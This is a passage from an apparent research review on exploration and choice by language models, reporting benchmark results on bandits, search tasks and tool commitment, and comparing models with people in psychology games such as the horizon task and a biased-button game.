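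Labels that suggested which option was better made the models explore less, which helped when the labels were accurate. When the researchers labelled the worst option "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story. OLMo's reached 1.00 in the clothing version, meaning it chose the worst option every time. Misleading labels affected Gemini less. Its regret was 0.27 or less except in a clothing task where the labels were types of garment and general knowledge suggested the wrong one, which raised it to 0.56.

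The models also explored more when payoffs were negative. Payoffs of −25, −50 and −75 have the same gaps as 75, 50 and 25, so the change should not affect a learner who knows only the rewards. In a separate test, the researchers fixed the model's first choice and its payoff, and Qwen and OLMo switched much more often when that payoff was negative. A mediocre first result may keep a model from exploring further just because the number is positive. Each main condition had only ten runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the largest effects of the labels are hard to attribute to chance.

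### Searching among too many options

Most real searches have too many options to try each one even once. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed three such tasks in *Failing to Explore*, each with traps that look promising early on but lead to poor results. In one, the model looks for the highest point on a hidden curve by naming positions and learning the height at each. The curve has seven low hills and one tall, narrow peak.

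With 48 tries, a simple program reached 97 per cent of the maximum height on average. It spread four fifths of its tries across the whole range and used the rest near the best point found. GPT-5 averaged 72 per cent with 48 tries and 85 per cent with 36, so the extra tries did not help it. In failed games, Qwen2.5-7B sampled a few distant points and then used most of its tries around a low hill.

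Another task had 15 true-or-false settings, and two thirds of the points depended on getting four particular settings right at once. No other feedback gave any clue about those four. A random guess gets them right one time in 16. The comparison program made 24 random guesses, which gave it a 79 per cent chance of getting all four right at least once, and then used its other 24 tries to improve the best guess. It scored 84 per cent of the maximum. Qwen2.5-7B, which tended to change only a few settings at a time, scored 45 per cent. GPT-5 came close to the program with 78 per cent, but in the third task, a search through branching paths, it scored 63 per cent and the program scored 96.

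These numbers are a poor guide to current models. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and the other models were small or also date from 2025. But more reasoning might not have solved the problem, since GPT-5-mini did worse on the curve and the paths with medium reasoning than with minimal reasoning. The researchers also designed both the traps and the programs, so the programs suited the tasks unusually well.

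### Checking too much and checking too little

A test with more recent models found that some explored too little because they kept checking the same few options. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory searching for a good protein variant. There are 160,000 candidates, of which 7 per cent work at all. The model gets 60 slightly inaccurate measurements, four in each of 15 rounds, and can use each on a new candidate or on one it has already measured. At the end it names one candidate and is scored on that candidate's true value.

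Karim and Keon used one artificial set of candidates and two based on real proteins, with names scrambled so a model could not rely on memory. The best candidate in each set is worth 8.76. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that tries small changes to the best candidate so far and repeats a fixed number of measurements in each round.

| Chooser | Repeat measurements, artificial set | Value of final choice | Repeat measurements, protein GB1 | Value of final choice |
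|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used most of their measurements to retest candidates. On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash tried an average of only 3.9 different candidates and DeepSeek 2.4. They chose well among the candidates they had measured, but had measured so few that the best of them was poor. Inaccurate readings can't fully explain the repeats, because at least half of each model's measurements were repeats even when every reading was exact. Giving the models a list of untried candidates sharply reduced the repeats, so they seem to have had trouble generating new candidates to test.

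Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem on the artificial set. It tried enough candidates but often accepted one after a single lucky reading, and in 78 per cent of searches it had measured its final choice only once. Long reasoning, sometimes more than 16,000 tokens before one round of measurements, did not prevent this. Of all the results for recent models, this is the closest to the human habit of drawing a firm conclusion from one case.

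GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest of the five, did about as well as the simple rule on GB1. Its slightly higher score may be due to chance. On the artificial set, it and the other models all scored slightly below the rule. The researchers chose the rule's number of repeats after seeing which worked best, an advantage the models did not have. The models also had no tools and no memory beyond the written record of results. An agent with software for analysing its measurements might search quite differently.

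### Committing after one example

The same model can wait for evidence in one setting and commit at once in another. In *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026), an agent receives 60 tasks of eight kinds, one at a time. It can make up to three reusable tools, each of which handles all later tasks of one kind. Three kinds are common, with about 17 tasks each, and the other five come up about twice each, but the agent has to discover which are which. Every sequence has a task of a rare kind among its first three, so an agent that makes a tool for each new kind as soon as it appears will use at least one on a rare kind. If the agent instead waits until a kind comes up again, the tool handles only one fewer task.

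In an abstract version, the tasks were coloured balls and the model decided which colours to keep. Claude Opus 4.8 made 4 per cent of its commitments the first time it saw a colour, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini, 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 28 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus wrote in its reasoning that it was "still gathering information". When the same sequences consisted of maths problems and the tools were computer scripts, the models made 88 to 100 per cent of their commitments on first encounter.

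In an intermediate version with maths problems but no scripts to write, first-sight commitments stayed at 33 per cent or below. In another, where the model had to write a script but the script's correctness did not affect the score, they rose to 85 per cent or more for every model except GPT-5.6 Sol, at 39 per cent. So these models can treat one example as weak evidence, but tend not to when they are writing code. A model that explores well in a bandit task may still commit too early in practical work.

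Researchers find it harder to tell whether a model has settled too early when they don't know the best strategy. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* compared the internal states of Llama 3.1 70B across repeated attempts at the same question. The more alike the states were at the fourth step, the less the attempts varied overall (a correlation of −0.35). But the measure detects only that the model has settled, not whether it is right, because attempts can agree by all making the same mistake.

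### Longer exploration

Small models explore poorly even when they have no other task. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed agents in three text-based worlds for up to 100 steps without giving them a task. Qwen2.5-7B discovered 22 per cent of the places, objects and other features on the paper's list, and Qwen3-4B discovered 28.5 per cent. Both often repeated the same actions or stopped early. Training Qwen3-4B to complete tasks reduced the share it discovered to 18.8 per cent.

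The strongest systems of 2026 can do far better. *ExplorationBench* (2026) gave ten systems an invented programming language and a manual that was wrong in many places. For instance, a command to print 100 produced 127. The systems wrote test programs over four rounds, saw the results and then had to solve 70 new problems. Each system made three separate attempts at learning the language. These were the scores of four of them, as percentages of problems solved:

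| System | Best attempt, before exploring | Best attempt, after exploring | Average of three attempts | Worst attempt | Given the correct rules instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8 | 89.0 | 73.5 | 49.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.0 | 88.1 | 79.5 | 73.8 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.4 | 79.0 | 39.7 | 6.2 | 79.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 | 79.0 | 38.7 | 5.7 | 53.8 |

On their best attempts, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved more problems after exploring than when they were given the correct rules. All ten systems scored 11 per cent or lower when they did additional thinking without test results, so the gains came from the evidence they gathered. The general claim that language models cannot explore is therefore out of date.

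The researchers also replayed the tests from each system's best attempt, so that the system saw the same evidence without choosing it. Nine of the ten systems then scored lower. Choosing the tests might help a system learn from them, but luck could explain part of the drop, because the comparison is between the best of three attempts and a single replay.

Luck mattered a good deal. Kimi K3's best and worst attempts were 73 points apart with the same budget. Scores varied much less when a system answered the same questions again after the same exploration. More exploration did not always help, as 6 of the 30 attempts at the programming language finished at least three points below an earlier score. A low score could come from poor tests or poor conclusions, and we can't tell which from the final score alone. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent of the four, with no attempt below 73 per cent,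 but in *AllocBench* it committed to every one of its scripts after a single example.

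## Models and people compared on the same sampling and choice tasks

Psychologists have small games that can show whether a player chose poor tests or drew poor conclusions from the results, and they have records of how people play them. Researchers have now given several of these games to both people and language models. Most of the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the gaps between models and people may have changed since. The comparisons also show that a model can match a person's score while playing very differently.

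### The horizon task

The earliest of these comparisons used the horizon task, a game from psychology that Robert Wilson and colleagues published in 2014 to isolate directed exploration. A player chooses between two slot machines. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes the usual design, in which one machine pays an average of 40 or 60 points and the other's average is 4 to 30 points higher or lower. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, for example one from the left machine and three from the right. The player then gets either one free choice or six.

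Researchers look mainly at the first free choice, when players in short and long games have the same amount of evidence and differ only in how many choices remain. Learning about the less-seen machine is useless in the short game, because the player will never choose again, but it may improve later choices in the long game. A simple liking for novelty would have the same effect in both games, so a player who picks the less-seen machine more often in long games is doing so to learn about it.

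Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave this task to GPT-3 in 2023, along with other classic experiments. Zhang and colleagues summarise the result as low regret with little directed exploration. In 2024, the test battery CogBench drew ten measures of behaviour from seven experiments, so that researchers could compare how models behave as well as how they score.

A more recent set of tests suggests that the gap between people and models in the horizon task remains, at least in small models. Hou (2026), in *S1CogBench*, showed eight models the records of six people and asked for the probability of each next choice. Most were small models that answer in a single step. The people chose the less-seen machine 10 percentage points more often when they had six choices left than when they had one. The models predicted a change of −0.5 to 2.6 points.

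One of these models, the four-billion-parameter Nox, nevertheless chose the better machine 86 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a simple learning rule that Hou fitted to people's choices. Nox also predicted people's choices almost as well as that rule did, typically giving a probability of 66.5 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with the rule's 67 per cent. A model can therefore earn more than people and predict most of what they do, yet miss the effect the task is designed to measure. The 10-point figure is rough because it comes from only six people, but all eight models fell reliably below it.

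### Finding the biased button

In the horizon task, every choice provides information and also earns a reward. Guiomar and colleagues separated the two with the four-button game described earlier, in which presses earn nothing and only the final answer counts. Fifty people took part in a live one-hour competition, and the 46 who finished played 100 games each. The models played a text version, with at least 1,400 games for each setting. In every round, the program hid up to three buttons at random, so players could not keep pressing a favourite.

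The researchers split each player's shortfall into a sampling loss and an inference loss. They calculated how often a perfect reasoner would name the right button from the evidence the player had gathered. The sampling loss is the best possible score, 68 per cent, minus the perfect reasoner's score, and the inference loss is the perfect reasoner's score minus the player's own.

| Player | Points lost through sampling | Points lost through inference | Right answers |
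|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 61% |
| Eight models with little reasoning, average | 8.0 | 13.9 | 46% |
| The same eight with extended reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 | 60% |
| GPT-5 with little reasoning | 7.3 | 15.6 | 45% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 6.4 | 1.9 | 60% |
| GPT-5 mini with extended reasoning | 4.1 | 1.2 | 63% |

People and models with extended reasoning were about equally accurate. People gathered nearly the best possible evidence but made mistakes in using it, while the models gathered worse evidence but used it well.

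The best policy in this game, as mentioned earlier, is to press the available button most likely to be the biased one, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the models stuck to one button and needed more variety. Suppose all four buttons are available, the first press, on A, shows red, and one press remains. A's chance of being the biased button has risen from 25 to 37.5 per cent. If the player presses A again and then names the most likely button, the answer will be right 44 per cent of the time. Pressing B instead leaves the chance of a right answer at 37.5 per cent, the same as not pressing at all, because A remains at least as likely as B whatever colour B shows.

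The models' problem was that they often pressed buttons the evidence had already made unlikely, and more variety would have made this worse. Guiomar and colleagues divided the probability of the button a model pressed by the probability of the most likely button available, so a perfect player would score 1. The eight models averaged 0.67 with little reasoning and 0.75 with extended reasoning. People followed the best policy more closely, especially when the program had hidden their favourite button and they had to find the next best.

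Even bad sampling loses few points in this game, so the 3.6-point gap between people and models is more substantial than it sounds. With little reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen, yet lost only 7.3 points by doing so. Ignoring the evidence in the final answer would lose 43 points. Extended reasoning removed about 11 points of inference loss (roughly four fifths) and 3 points of sampling loss (just over a third). It therefore helped inference more, but the difference is smaller in proportional terms than in raw points.

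One of the published games shows an inference error of the kind that produces false beliefs about groups. The first two presses were on button C, and both showed red. After 15 rounds, C had shown red in five of seven presses and A in three of four. By Bayes' rule, A was the most likely to be the biased button, at 44 per cent to C's 29, and it was in fact the biased one. With little reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote that C had shown red twice and answered C. With extended reasoning, the same model counted all 15 results and answered A. The researchers chose this game as an illustration. They also fitted memory parameters to the models' choices and found that the models that played worse often gave too much weight to either the earliest or the latest evidence.

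People sampled well in the button game, but the game fixes the number of presses, so it measures which buttons they choose and not when they stop. Their good sampling therefore doesn't contradict the face experiments, where their main mistake was stopping too early.

All 36 combinations of model and setting had a higher sampling loss than people, and the difference was statistically significant for all but Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, which lost 2.8 points. People's scores also varied widely, from 37 to 77 per cent correct. The researchers tested only one version of the game, and they note that a different number of buttons or a weaker bias might change how much reasoning helps.

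### When players decide how much to look

Studies that let models and people choose how much evidence to gather have conflicting results. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave models and 198 students a choice between a safe and a risky option, such as two responses to a disease outbreak. Before choosing, they could open cards describing details such as the options' costs and timing. The models opened almost as many cards as they were allowed, averaging 2.00 with a limit of two, at least 2.98 with a limit of three and at least 3.98 with a limit of four. The students could open up to four, but in some decisions they opened one or none.

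The conditions differed slightly. Students read each card before deciding whether to open another, while the models had to name all their cards in advance and so could not stop when an early card answered the question. If a model named none, the program asked again. Still, the result resembles the behaviour of the search agents that kept querying a broken tool until they reached their limit.

Hou found the reverse in a task called Mouselab, in which a player can uncover hidden payoffs before the program picks a route. Uncovering payoffs was free for the models, so the best plan was to uncover them all. Four of the seven open models uncovered nothing in any game, two uncovered a single payoff, and Qwen3.5-4B uncovered 15.5 on average. One of the four that uncovered nothing was Intern-Decision, which its developers trained from Qwen3.5-4B to give fast, structured decisions.

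That training may have removed the models' tendency to gather information or, more simply, some models may have picked "Stop" because it was always listed first. In both studies, the number of observations seems to depend heavily on how the researchers posed the task, so it is weak evidence that models in general gather more or less information than people do.

### Stable and drifting payoffs

Zhang and colleagues compared models with people in two bandit tasks, using human choices that other researchers had already collected. In the stable task, 45 people each played 20 games of ten rounds with two slot machines. The machines' average payoffs were fixed within a game and typically lay within 10 points of zero. In the drifting task, 31 people chose among four machines for 300 rounds. The machines began with averages of 20, 40, 60 and 80 points, and each average then moved a little at random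 every round while tending back towards 50. An initially poor machine could become the best, so players needed to check neglected machines from time to time.

To describe how each player explored, the researchers fitted this formula to the choices:

$$P(a_t = k) \propto \exp\big\{\beta\,[\,Q_k(t) + \varphi\, S_k(t) + \rho\, I_k(t)\,]\big\}$$

$Q_k$ is the estimated payoff of machine $k$ and $S_k$ is the uncertainty about it. $I_k$ is 1 if the player chose machine $k$ in the previous round and 0 otherwise. A higher $\varphi$ means more directed exploration, a higher $\rho$ means a stronger habit of repeating the last choice, and a lower $\beta$ means more random choices. The researchers could turn thinking on or off in Gemini 2.5 Flash and set it to low or high in OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-R1 always thinks before it answers.

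| Player | Stable: $\beta$ | Stable: $\varphi$ | Stable: regret | Drifting: $\beta$ | Drifting: $\varphi$ | Drifting: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 11.3 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 1,509 |
| o3-mini, low thinking | 0.38 | 1.20 | 11.9 | 0.07 | −6.56 | 3,064 |
| o3-mini, high thinking | 0.42 | 2.56 | 14.1 | 0.10 | −4.19 | 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 0.15 | 0.36 | 19.7 | 0.10 | −4.19 | 2,551 |
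| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 0.45 | 1.10 | 15.7 | 0.11 | −2.93 | 1,551 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.59 | 3.61 | 14.0 | 0.14 | −2.46 | 1,532 |
| UCB | 0.68 | 1.40 | 14.7 | 0.06 | −9.98 | 2,308 |

In the stable task, thinking moved the models' exploration closer to people's or past it in the same direction. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash's $\beta$ and $\varphi$ almost exactly matched the human values, while DeepSeek-R1 explored uncertain machines far more than people did.

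In the formula, the uncertainty about each machine starts at 10 points, and one try reduces it to about 3. For a person, the untried machine therefore gets a bonus of 1.08 × 7, or about 7.5 points. The habit of repeating the last choice adds about 1 point for the machine just tried, so people are as likely to switch as to stay when the first machine's estimated payoff is about 6 points. The same calculation gives about 20 points for DeepSeek-R1, so it usually tried the second machine even after an excellent first result. For GPT-4o mini with no written reasoning, the figure is −2, so it tended to stay even when the first machine looked slightly worse than average.

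Exploring more did not reliably reduce regret in games this short, and the models that explored most like people did not have the lowest regret. The two machines' averages differ by about 11 points in a typical game, so each regret in the table is equivalent to one or two wrong choices. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to think out loud raised its $\varphi$ from −0.22 to 2.55, but its regret also rose, from 10.9 to 16.6.

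In the drifting task, by contrast, thinking cut regret sharply, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning had more than twice as much regret. Yet every model had a negative $\varphi$, meaning it tended to avoid the machines it should have been least sure about. People chose the machine that looked best in 77 per cent of rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84 per cent, which apparently made up for checking uncertain machines less often.

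A player with a negative $\varphi$ may still explore. UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty, yet it had one of the lowest values in the drifting task. This is probably because UCB counts how often it has tried a machine, while the formula assumes that uncertainty grows again whenever a machine goes untried. UCB and the models may both have treated old results as if they were still valid. Consistent with this, the researchers also found that UCB and the models chose the best-looking machine most often around round 50, as though the payoffs were fixed, and then had to adjust. People chose it at a fairly steady rate throughout.

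The human estimate is also less certain than it looks in the table. When the researchers left the habit of repeating choices out of the formula, people's $\varphi$ in the drifting task fell to 0.16, which is not clearly different from zero. The models' values were negative with either formula, so the evidence that models and people differ is stronger than the evidence that people seek out uncertain machines. Each model played the drifting task only 15 times. The 31 people were all men, mostly university students, in the placebo condition of a drug study.

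Not every model explored too little. Zhang and colleagues also measured how quickly each model's exploration declined as it gained experience. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly reduced their exploration and kept choosing erratically. o3-mini stood out among the models tested for giving up exploration too soon.

### Following the last outcome

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Idan Horowitz and Ori Plonsky compared 110 people with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each player chose between two options 100 times and saw both payoffs after every choice. Players therefore had no need to explore, and because they all had equally good evidence, any difference between them came from how they used it. The models either played in a running chat or received the full list of results with every new question.

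In one task, option A always gave 0 points, while option B gained 1 point nine times in ten and lost 10 points otherwise. B loses 0.1 points on average, so A is the better choice. People chose B 71 per cent of the time, as though the rare loss mattered less than it should, which psychologists call underweighting of rare events. When the researchers reversed the signs, so that B usually lost 1 point and occasionally gained 10, people chose B only 28 per cent of the time, although it was now the better option. The models made the same mistakes, often to a greater degree.

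Horowitz and Plonsky then compared each choice with the option that had paid more in the previous round. The "expected" columns show how often the two would match if the last outcome had no influence. If a player chooses B with probability $p$ in the first task, the expected rate is $0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$.

| Player | Rare loss: chose B | Followed last outcome | Expected | Rare gain: chose B | Followed last outcome | Expected |
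|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 67% | 67% | 28% | 69% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full list | 74% | 81% | 69% | 16% | 93% | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 85% | 94% | 78% | 14% | 96% | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini, full list | 90% | 98% | 82% | 33% | 76% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 82% | 91% | 76% | 49% | 56% | 51% |

In the task with a rare loss, Gemini with the full list chose B about as often as people did, but that average alone does not show that the model reproduced the human bias. People followed the last outcome no more often than the expected figure, while Gemini did so 12 points more often. GPT-4o mini with the full list followed it almost every time.

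Relying on a small sample can explain both averages. If a player recalls one past round at random and picks the option that did better in it, they choose B 90 per cent of the time in the first task and 10 per cent in the second. If they recall three rounds, the figures are 73 and 27 per cent, very close to people's 71 and 28. So people chose as though they consulted about three past rounds from anywhere in the game. GPT-4o mini had the full list of earlier results, but in the first task it chose as though it consulted only the latest round.

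This simple account doesn't capture everything people do. The influence of a rare outcome on their choices is weakest three rounds later, then grows again. In earlier studies, it peaked 12 to 15 rounds after the event. Psychologists call this the wavy recency effect and suggest that it happens because people look for patterns, as if they think another rare event is becoming due. The models reacted strongly in the next round, but the effect had almost gone by the round after that.

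Surprise also makes people switch, even when it favours the option they just chose. People who had just avoided B chose it next 58 per cent of the time after it lost 10 points, compared with 48 per cent after an ordinary gain, and no model showed this increase.

The models did not always follow the last outcome. In the task with a rare gain, GPT-4o mini in a chat usually switched options when its own payoff was zero or negative, so it alternated between the two. In another task, where B was never worse than A and often better, Gemini with the full list chose the option with the higher running average 96 per cent of the time. Both models were small and had to answer with a single letter, so these findings may not apply to models that reason before answering.

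Models also seem to react less than people to recent events in some tasks. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated an experiment in which people forecast demand for a product from past sales. When demand was stable, the best forecast ignored the latest change. People gave that change a weight of 0.59, and the models gave it some weight, but less than people did. Following the last outcome therefore seems to be specific to some models and tasks rather than a general feature of how models learn.

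### What training does to the resemblance

Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions or reason. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how this further training affects how closely models resemble people. They collected transcripts from hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants. For each response a participant gave, they showed a model the transcript up to that point and measured the probability it assigned to that response.

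Further training made the predictions worse in almost every comparison. The average loss was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But in the Qwen family, the loss for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the original text predictors kept improving. More decisive answers explain only part of the loss. The effect was largest in experiments on language and reasoning, so it is not mainly about exploration.

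This seems to conflict with the bandit results, in which thinking made some models more like people, but the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues compared average tendencies while a model made its own choices in one game. Binz and colleagues measured how well a model predicts each of a particular person's responses, including mistakes. A model could match people's average exploration and still be poor at predicting when a given person will explore.

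Training a model on human choices improves its predictions of people but does not necessarily make it play like a person. Centaur, which was trained on data from psychology experiments, predicted people better than its base model did, even in new tasks, but it scored close to chance in the button game. Minitaur, a smaller model trained on the same kind of data, was the best open model at predicting people's choices in Hou's card-sorting game, in which the rule changed. In another of Hou's tasks, where the better of two options changed from time to time, Minitaur chose the same option in all 800 rounds.

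The history that the models receive may explain the contrast. A model predicting a person's next choice receives that person's record, which already includes the results of the person's exploration, whereas a model playing for itself has only the results of its own choices.

### The same average or the same process

A model's score is not enough to tell whether it chooses as people do. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave five models and 120 people the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks, two of which lose in the long run. All five models scored higher than people. The two good decks paid the same on average, and people drew from both about equally by the last ten rounds, whereas each model favoured one of them. Models in the hiring game also got good results while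 dividing their choices unevenly between equal options.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared how models and people chose between gambles when they read the odds and when they saw a list of past outcomes. The leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, chose more like people when both saw the list. But the models' choices had hardly moved away from those of an ideal calculator, while people's choices had moved closer to the ideal, so the increase in similarity probably came mostly from the change in people's choices.

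The order of choices can show differences between people and models that averages don't. In a potion-mixing game, many people tried the first ingredient with the second, then the third, then the fourth, and so on. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that people tested combinations in this kind of order about 13 times on average, although individuals varied widely. No model showed a similar pattern, even when the researchers shortened its record of the game to imitate human memory.

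Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, conclude that agreement between people's and models' choices can't by itself show that the same mechanism produced them. A model can still estimate how many people will take a gamble if it has the right average for that gamble, but to predict what people will do when something changes, such as the number of choices left, it must respond to the change as people do. The horizon task is a good test of this, and none of Hou's eight models passed it.

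The process also determines whether a mistaken belief will last. Suppose groups A and B both succeed nine times in ten, and the hiring manager stops hiring from B after one failure. A model that stays with a group after a success and switches after a failure will also move to A, but it will return to B as soon as someone from A fails, which takes ten hires on average. Until then, the model's hiring record would be identical to the manager's. The model would then gather new evidence about B without any prompting, but it would switch back to A after one more failure.

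## Why models under-explore: the proposed causes and their tests

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why language models under-explore, and each predicts that a different change would help. For example, a model that stops trying an option may have misread the record of past results, or may have read it correctly and still not explored further. The model's choices can be identical in both cases, but a clearer record would help only in the first.

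The most useful tests change one part of the task, such as the form of the record, and keep the rest the same, so any difference in the choices comes from that change. Other studies fit formulas to a model's choices or look for patterns in its internal activity, which shows what correlates with poor exploration but not necessarily what causes it.

### Poor bookkeeping

If models explore too little because they make mistakes tallying past rounds, they should explore enough when given the averages and counts.

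Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested single decisions as well as whole games. They showed GPT-3.5 records of 30 rounds with five buttons and asked for the next choice. They used 50 records each from random play, UCB and Thompson sampling. The ranges below cover the three kinds of record.

| Chooser | Picked the button with the highest average | Picked the least-tried button |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, list of rounds | 34–50% | 24–30% |
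| GPT-3.5, averages and counts instead | 82–94% | 0–28% |
| GPT-3.5, list and chain-of-thought | 50–84% | 0–12% |
| GPT-3.5, list and a hint to explore | 18–22% | 38–60% |
| UCB | 55–84% | 9–46% |
| Thompson sampling | 53–60% | 12–30% |

The first two rows differ only in the form of the record, so comparing them gives causal evidence that GPT-3.5 had trouble with the list. When it was given the averages, it usually found the leading button. But it also became much greedier, and on records produced by UCB or Thompson sampling it never picked the least-tried button. Its mistakes with the list had apparently made it try neglected buttons by accident.

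Better bookkeeping can therefore reduce exploration. This fits the results from the full games, where a summary alone did not stop GPT-4 from abandoning the best button. Newer models make fewer mistakes with simple lists, yet GPT-5 settled early on one of two peers even when it had a summary of their records. Poor bookkeeping is still a plausible cause when the record is complicated, but it can't explain failures when the model already has the averages.

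The table also shows that a single choice reveals little about a strategy. UCB picked the least-tried button 46 per cent of the time on randomly generated records and 9 per cent of the time on records of its own choices. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that decisions in one round aren't enough to tell whether a model is too greedy.

### Greedy choice

If models explore too little because they choose greedily, we would expect them to stop trying new options early on, and to do much better when forced to try every option.

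Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested three of Google's open Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. Each model played 64 games of 50 rounds. The researchers measured coverage, the share of buttons the model tried at least once. With ten buttons and chain-of-thought prompting, coverage was 40 per cent for the smallest model and 65 per cent for the other two. Without chain-of-thought, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons. Coverage hardly grew after the first ten rounds, because the models kept returning to the best of the few buttons they had tried.

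With 20 buttons, the larger models tried only about nine. This was not clearly a mistake, because UCB uses 20 of its 50 rounds to try every button once. The two larger models had lower regret than UCB in this version. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the game being short.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the software tried every button once before the model took over. The 27-billion-parameter model's regret then fell almost to UCB's level. The model could evidently choose well among these buttons once it had a result from each, so much of its earlier regret came from never trying some of them.

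However, the greedy rule often fails even after one try of each button when the buttons' success rates are close. The rule also does not describe every model that gets stuck. Krishnamurthy and colleagues reject the idea that GPT-4 simply follows it, because the model's choices were mostly greedy in their easier game, where the greedy rule works well, but often not in the harder one.

A greedy player also needs a starting estimate for options it has not tried, and this may explain why payoffs below zero make models explore more. Suppose it assumes an untried option pays zero. If the three options pay 75, 50 and 25, the player stays with whichever one it tries first. If they pay −25, −50 and −75, each result is worse than zero, so the player tries all three before settling on the best.

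Similarly, Austin and colleagues propose that models judge rewards against an expected scale learned from text. They also found that misleading labels had much less influence when rewards were negative. Then even an option with an attractive name gives a disappointing result, and the model tries another.

### Copying frequent choices

Language models learn to continue text, so a model may repeat a choice just because it appears often in the record. Each repetition would add another copy to the record, making further repetition more likely. Copying is hard to distinguish from greedy choice in an ordinary game, because the button that looks best is usually the one the model has pressed most.

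Schmied and colleagues separated the tendency to repeat frequent choices from greediness by writing the choice histories themselves. They generated random play with ten buttons, repeated the last choice up to 100 more times, and looked at what the model did next. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button up to 96 per cent of the time, even when that button gave low rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14 per cent of the time and usually chose greedily instead.

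Because the researchers controlled the history, the experiment is causal evidence that repetition alone can drive a small model's choices. It also shows that a larger model can lose this habit and still explore too little. Schmied and colleagues suspect the habit comes from the first stage of training, because similar copying appears in other systems trained to imitate examples, but they did not test this.

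### Describing a good strategy without following it

Some models can work out what a good algorithm would do but then do something else. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap. If this gap is a major cause of under-exploration, teaching a model the right strategy will not be enough to fix it.

The 27-billion-parameter model was told to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate every button's score and then act on the scores, using up to 2,048 tokens for each choice. Its working identified the right button in 87 per cent of rounds. In those rounds, it chose that button only 21 per cent of the time and took the greedy option 58 per cent of the time (64 per cent according to the paper's introduction).

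The greedy option here means the button with the highest score among those the model had already tried. It differs from the correct choice only when an untried button has the highest score overall. So in its typical failure, the model calculated the highest score for a button it had never pressed, but pressed one it had already tried.

A similar gap appeared in another model after training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen 2.5 on worked examples of UCB in games where every reward was 0 or 1. When the trained model was given negative rewards, it often miscalculated the scores and then chose without using the results. The search agents showed the same gap when they wrote that a tool's output was useless but kept querying it.

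The term "gap" describes a mismatch between the model's written working and its choice, but doesn't explain it. A greedy habit might override correct working, or the working might have little to do with how the model chooses. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing the scores in the working and checking whether the choice changes.

### Memory that favours early or recent evidence

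A language model's prompt contains the whole record of its results, so none of it is lost as it might be from a person's memory. But the model may still give some results too much weight. Overweighting early results would make it keep choosing the option that looked best at first, despite later evidence, while it would switch options too easily if it overweighted recent ones.

Guiomar and colleagues looked for both patterns in the four-button game by fitting a formula to each player's choices. By Bayes' rule, the result of press $u$ should change the player's belief about each button by a certain amount, $\Delta h_u$, measured on a logarithmic scale. The player's memory after $t$ presses is a weighted sum of these changes:

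$$h_t = \sum_{u=1}^{t} w_{t,u}\,\Delta h_u, \qquad
w_{t,u} = \begin{cases} e^{-\beta(t-u)} & \beta > 0 \\ 1 & \beta = 0 \\ e^{\beta(u-1)} & \beta < 0 \end{cases}$$

With $\beta = 0$, every result counts equally. A positive $\beta$ gives older results less weight, and a negative one gives later results less weight. When choosing the next button to press, the player scores each button $k$ as follows:

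$$\text{score}_k = m\,\frac{n_t}{T}\,h_{t-1,k} + \gamma\, i_k + \text{fixed preferences}$$

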